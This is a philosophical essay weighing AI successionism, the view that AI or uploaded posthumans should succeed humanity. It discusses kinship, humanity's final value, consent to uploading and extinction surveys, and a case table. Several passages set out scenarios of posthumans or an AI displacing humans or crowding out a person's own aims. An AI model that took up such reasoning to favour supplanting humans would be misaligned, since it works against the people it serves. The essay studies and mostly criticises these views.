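People who welcome AI as humanity's rightful heir are now called AI successionists. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) explains that they expect AI to become our moral superior, and so think it wrong to restrain AI or even to align it with human values. In September 2025, Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

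The organizer, an AI market researcher named Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have blissful experiences that we can't imagine, we should let it. But nobody knows how to check whether an AI is conscious, as we can check whether a torch is lit. The comparison also leaves out that a torch can light another and keep burning, so passing consciousness on to AI need not mean replacing humanity.

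A researcher from a major AI company gave Samuel a different reason. He thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI has learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on. This would make the AI a cultural heir at best. Hans Moravec had a similar idea in 1988. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his prediction of a world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have usurped it.

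Nobody knows how common these views are. Samuel denies that they are fringe, but people can attend a symposium without agreeing with it, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that AI should remain a tool. According to Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun found mostly more ordinary motives in her Silicon Valley interviews, and only a few people who hoped that machines would run the world.

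According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, successionism spreads partly because it relieves an uncomfortable feeling. People building something that might destroy humanity will feel better if they decide that humanity isn't worth much. This may be true, but Shiller makes a similar criticism of the other side, comparing its attachment to its own species to a bias in favor of one's own sex or race. Either side's belief could be true even if people have a bad motive for holding it.

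### The human prejudice

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defended our attachment to our own species. He denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans could be less important than some other creature. We value things from a human point of view, he thought, and he saw no mistake in giving special weight to the fact that someone is human. He imagined benevolent aliens, much wiser than we are, coming to manage our affairs. Williams thought the right question to ask anyone who tried to judge the aliens' plans by a neutral standard was which side that person was on.

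Finneron-Burns uses Williams's view to explain why it matters to us that *humans* reason and make art. She concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This conclusion seems too strong. In case E, people die out for an unrelated reason, so the AI takes nothing from them. If the AI is conscious and happy, someone can wish that people were still around and still think its existence is better than a dead planet. Although kinship can explain why our absence would be a loss to us, it gives no reason to dismiss another being's happiness entirely.

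Sauchelli objects that an appeal to kinship needs a further reason to support it. He has a point, because feelings of kinship vary widely. Racists feel kinship with only part of the species, and some people feel closer to a chatbot than to a stranger in another country. If our great-grandchildren grow up with machines and regard them as family, an argument based only on kinship would give them no reason to regret being replaced by those machines.

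In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She simply prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to randomly chosen people with similar traits. She offers no reason beyond this preference, which she says biology gave her.

The biological origin doesn't do much to justify favoring our own species, since people also inherit a taste for revenge, which most of them try to restrain. The comparison with families is a better argument. A mother may spend her money on her own children even if other children would benefit more from it, but she may not steal other children's food. If kinship with our species works in the same way, we may go on having human children but may not mistreat artificial minds that already exist. This is a good answer to Shiller's comparison with racism, because racists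 harm actual people, whereas nobody suffers if we decline to build his happy machines.

Shiller can reply that the polluters in his argument don't make any particular person worse off either, and we still condemn them. But pollution leaves people with harder lives than others could have had, for a small gain to us. People who choose to have human children give them ordinary lives, and most people don't think that is wrong. Those who think parents must always produce the greatest possible well-being will disagree, but they disagree with Panickssery about how much morality can demand rather than about machines.

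Samuel's own reply to the successionists is that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". Conscious machines could say the same about themselves. Her argument gives us no reason to step aside for machines that don't exist yet, but it would also be a reason to protect those machines once they existed.

### Keeping something because it is valuable

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick gives a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on kinship. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only because it is useful to someone. He thinks the things that make it special include complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. We can respond to this value by cherishing and protecting humanity without wanting more of it, so Frick can say that humanity should last a long time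 without also saying that the Earth should hold as many people as possible.

Finneron-Burns points out a gap in this argument. We can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without carving a second one, but humans die, so cherishing the existing humans and creating no more would allow extinction. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this conclusion, so the value he has in mind must belong to humanity as a continuing whole.

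Machines might one day have everything on Frick's list. If humanity is valuable because of its abilities, a successor with greater abilities might seem more valuable. But the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism* that when a particular thing is valuable, we have a reason to keep it, even if we could exchange it for something somewhat better. Few people would let a museum burn an old painting to make room for a slightly finer one. They value the painting because it is beautiful, but this doesn't mean that any equally beautiful object could replace it.

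One contributor to *Alignment and succession* imagines an engineered forest with handholds on the trees, fireflies to light the paths, and bears that never attack people. The contributor would love to have such a forest but wouldn't want it to replace all the others.

Cohen did not claim that we should always keep existing things over better replacements, so a large enough improvement could still outweigh the loss of humanity. His argument also gives no reason to keep humanity exactly as it is, since a tradition can change a great deal and remain the same tradition. Uploads who carried on human mathematics, quarrels and jokes without a break might continue what Frick wants to cherish. They would also have a sense of history in a way that the AI in case E could not, because they would remember some of that history.

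### Transforming the human line or displacing it

Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that talk of successionists draws attention away from a larger group. Successionists want to build machines from scratch that would displace us. Others in Silicon Valley reject this and want posthumans to be human beings transformed by enhancement and uploading. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and thinks they disagree only about which kind of extinction is best.

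Of the five cases, B and C transform people, and E displaces them. Case D starts as transformation but may end as displacement if the AI's aims gradually replace the woman's. Transformation at least gives people now alive a chance to enjoy the better lives themselves.

Kinship does not guarantee good treatment, because enhanced relatives could also push the rest of us out. *Unpicking extinction* includes the argument that superhumans who killed everyone else would be our murderers and hardly worthy successors, whereas it need not be bad if all of humanity gradually changed into something else. How a successor came to power may therefore matter more than whether it descends from us.

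Torres also distinguishes two steps: creating or becoming posthumans, and letting them replace humanity. People who hold the *coexistence view* accept only the first step, while people who hold the *replacement view* accept both. Torres thinks that the first step would lead to the second in practice, but that prediction doesn't show what anybody wants. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written hopefully about uploads, would probably never say in public that our species should die out. His hopes might lead to extinction, but that doesn't make him pro-extinctionist, just as risking cancer by smoking doesn't mean that a person wants cancer.

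It can be hard to tell what someone wants even from a plain statement. On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", the image Altman had used in 2017. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus found it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that we are building a successor species.

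Musk's words are consistent with these readings but don't imply them. He said what would make the bootloader a success, not what should happen to it afterwards. A mother can likewise think it a success that her children went far without agreeing to die once they have left home. But a bootloader has no more work to do once the computer is running, so anyone who thinks of humanity this way needs another reason to keep it. The remark is also surprising from Musk because, according to Vox, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused him of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over.

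### Would posthumans keep humans around?

Torres's argument against coexistence runs as follows:

1. Posthumans would run the world, and humans would be of no use to them.
2. Humans would go on using resources that posthumans could put to what they considered better purposes.
3. So posthumans would have a reason to get rid of humans and no reason to keep them.
4. So humans would soon die out.

Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, denies the first premise and argues that AI would keep us because we are very useful. This is little comfort, because usefulness can end. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about three million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. The number of horses later rose again because people enjoyed riding them. If humans are in a similar position, their survival might depend on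 whether posthumans like them.

The history of the horse also shows the flaw in the third premise. People keep many things they have no use for, such as elderly dogs and ruined castles, because they care about them. Posthumans who began as humans might care about their unconverted parents and friends, at least at first. But Torres could reply that caring often protects very little. People are fond of wild animals, yet wild mammals now make up only about 4% of the total weight of mammals, and people and livestock make up nearly all the rest.

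The second premise becomes weaker as posthumans become more powerful. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so beings who could collect the rest would gain almost nothing by taking Earth's share. Forethought, a research group, suggests a deal like this, in which current values would govern our region of space and distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. Leaving Earth alone would be a small sacrifice, but that protects humans only from posthumans who care about them at least a little or who keep their promises. It also wouldn't protect humans in the early years, when everyone would still be competing for the same land and electricity.

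Torres calls lasting coexistence "totally implausible", which is a stronger claim than the argument supports. The argument does show that humans would depend on the goodwill of beings who didn't need them and whose motives might change over thousands of years. Anyone who proposes coexistence should therefore explain what would sustain it during the first decades, before there was room for everyone.

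### What consent can settle

Many defenders of merging say that it should be voluntary. If an adult understands the risks and chooses to upload, the people who run the scanner don't wrong her, even if she doesn't survive. People are free to take other risks, such as racing motorcycles. But her consent doesn't make the copy her, and if the copy is someone new, she can't consent for it. The copy would wake up remembering that it agreed to become a program, although it had never agreed to anything.

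A right to refuse is of little use if the consequences of refusing are too severe. If employers hire only people with implants, people still have the right to refuse one, but they can't get a job if they do. Other people may want to convert but not be allowed to. A biologist at Samuel's table expected that only a select group would make the transition, and The Nation predicts that billionaires would keep the digital afterlife for themselves.

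Many individual choices don't add up to a collective one. If 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people converted, 83 million would remain, about as many as live in Germany and more than enough to continue the species. Converting would not in itself wrong those who remained. But they would depend on power stations, courts and armies that converts controlled, and they would never have agreed to that. A vote beforehand wouldn't solve this, since a majority can't consent on behalf of a minority.

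Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted for machines to replace people. Amodei denies wanting humans to surrender their free will to AI and says that legitimate democratic processes should govern it. Obsolete answers that such a process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology. This standard is demanding for most inventions but reasonable for a change that later voters could not reverse.

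The species could also end without anyone's rights being violated, if everyone freely decided not to have children. Finneron-Burns points out that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans, and forcing people to become parents would be an ugly example. A person can therefore believe that extinction would be a terrible loss and that nobody may use force to prevent it.

Children who are not yet born can't consent to anything, including being human. Whether they would be content once they existed is a poor test, because their designers could make them content in advance. Vera doesn't mind that her engineers edited out her wish to live, and a machine built to enjoy servitude would thank its makers.

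It is more helpful to ask which choices a child will have later. A daughter born with a human body could decide to upload at 40, but a child who began as software would have no human body to go back to. Parents who are unsure therefore have a reason to have human children. Shiller might reply that the daughter would endure 40 years of avoidable illness and heartbreak in order to have this choice. Most people would probably think the choice is worth that suffering, though the daughter is the one who would go through it.

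### Surveys on human extinction

Torres jokes that of the about 8.3 billion people on Earth, about 8.3 billion don't want digital posthumans to take over. That is probably close to the truth, but it isn't a survey result. Polls about fear of AI, like the one Truthdig cites, don't measure what people think of a successor to humanity.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how people judge extinction itself, with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British universities. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They said which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad should choose the difference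 between the second and third, because the death of the last 20% also prevents all future generations.

In the basic version, only about a quarter of the British participants gave that answer. The share rose to nearly half when the catastrophe sterilized people without killing them, and to about three-quarters when participants were told that humanity would otherwise have a very long future, better than the present in every way.

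Of these versions, sterilization is the closest to Shiller's peaceful decline, although he wants that decline to be voluntary. The results suggest that people think mainly about the deaths when they judge a catastrophe, and that more of them notice the loss of the future when nobody dies. They also care how good that future would be. Successionists could cite this as support only by assuming that it extends to successors, because the question described a good future for human beings. A fair test would describe the same peaceful extinction twice, once with a happy successor and once without. No large survey seems to have done this.

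### Verdicts on the five cases

The table supposes, as before, that everyone takes the same path, and that in case E people die out for an unrelated reason.

| Case | Transformed or displaced | Shiller's standard | Kinship with human beings | Humanity's final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: implant and assistant | Neither | Gain if lives improve | No loss | Kept |
| B: part-by-part replacement | Transformed | Gain if lives improve and the patients stay conscious | Little or no loss | Kept |
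| C: scan and copy | Transformed | Gain if the uploads are conscious and live better | Loss of human bodies | Partly kept, if the uploads carry on human life and culture |
| D: AI takes over the thinking | Transformed at first, perhaps displaced later | Gain if the AI is conscious and lives better | Loss once the bodies die | Kept only as far as people shaped what the AI values |
| E: AI built from scratch | Displaced, though not by force | Gain if the AI is conscious and lives better | Loss | Lost, though the AI may have value of its own |

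Case D is the hardest to agree to in advance. The woman consents to a transformation at 30. If the AI's aims gradually crowd out her own by the time she is 80, she will have been displaced without anyone having had to ask for her consent again. She could guard against this by making the arrangement expire every few years unless she renewed it with the AI switched off, but only while her brain could still function alone.
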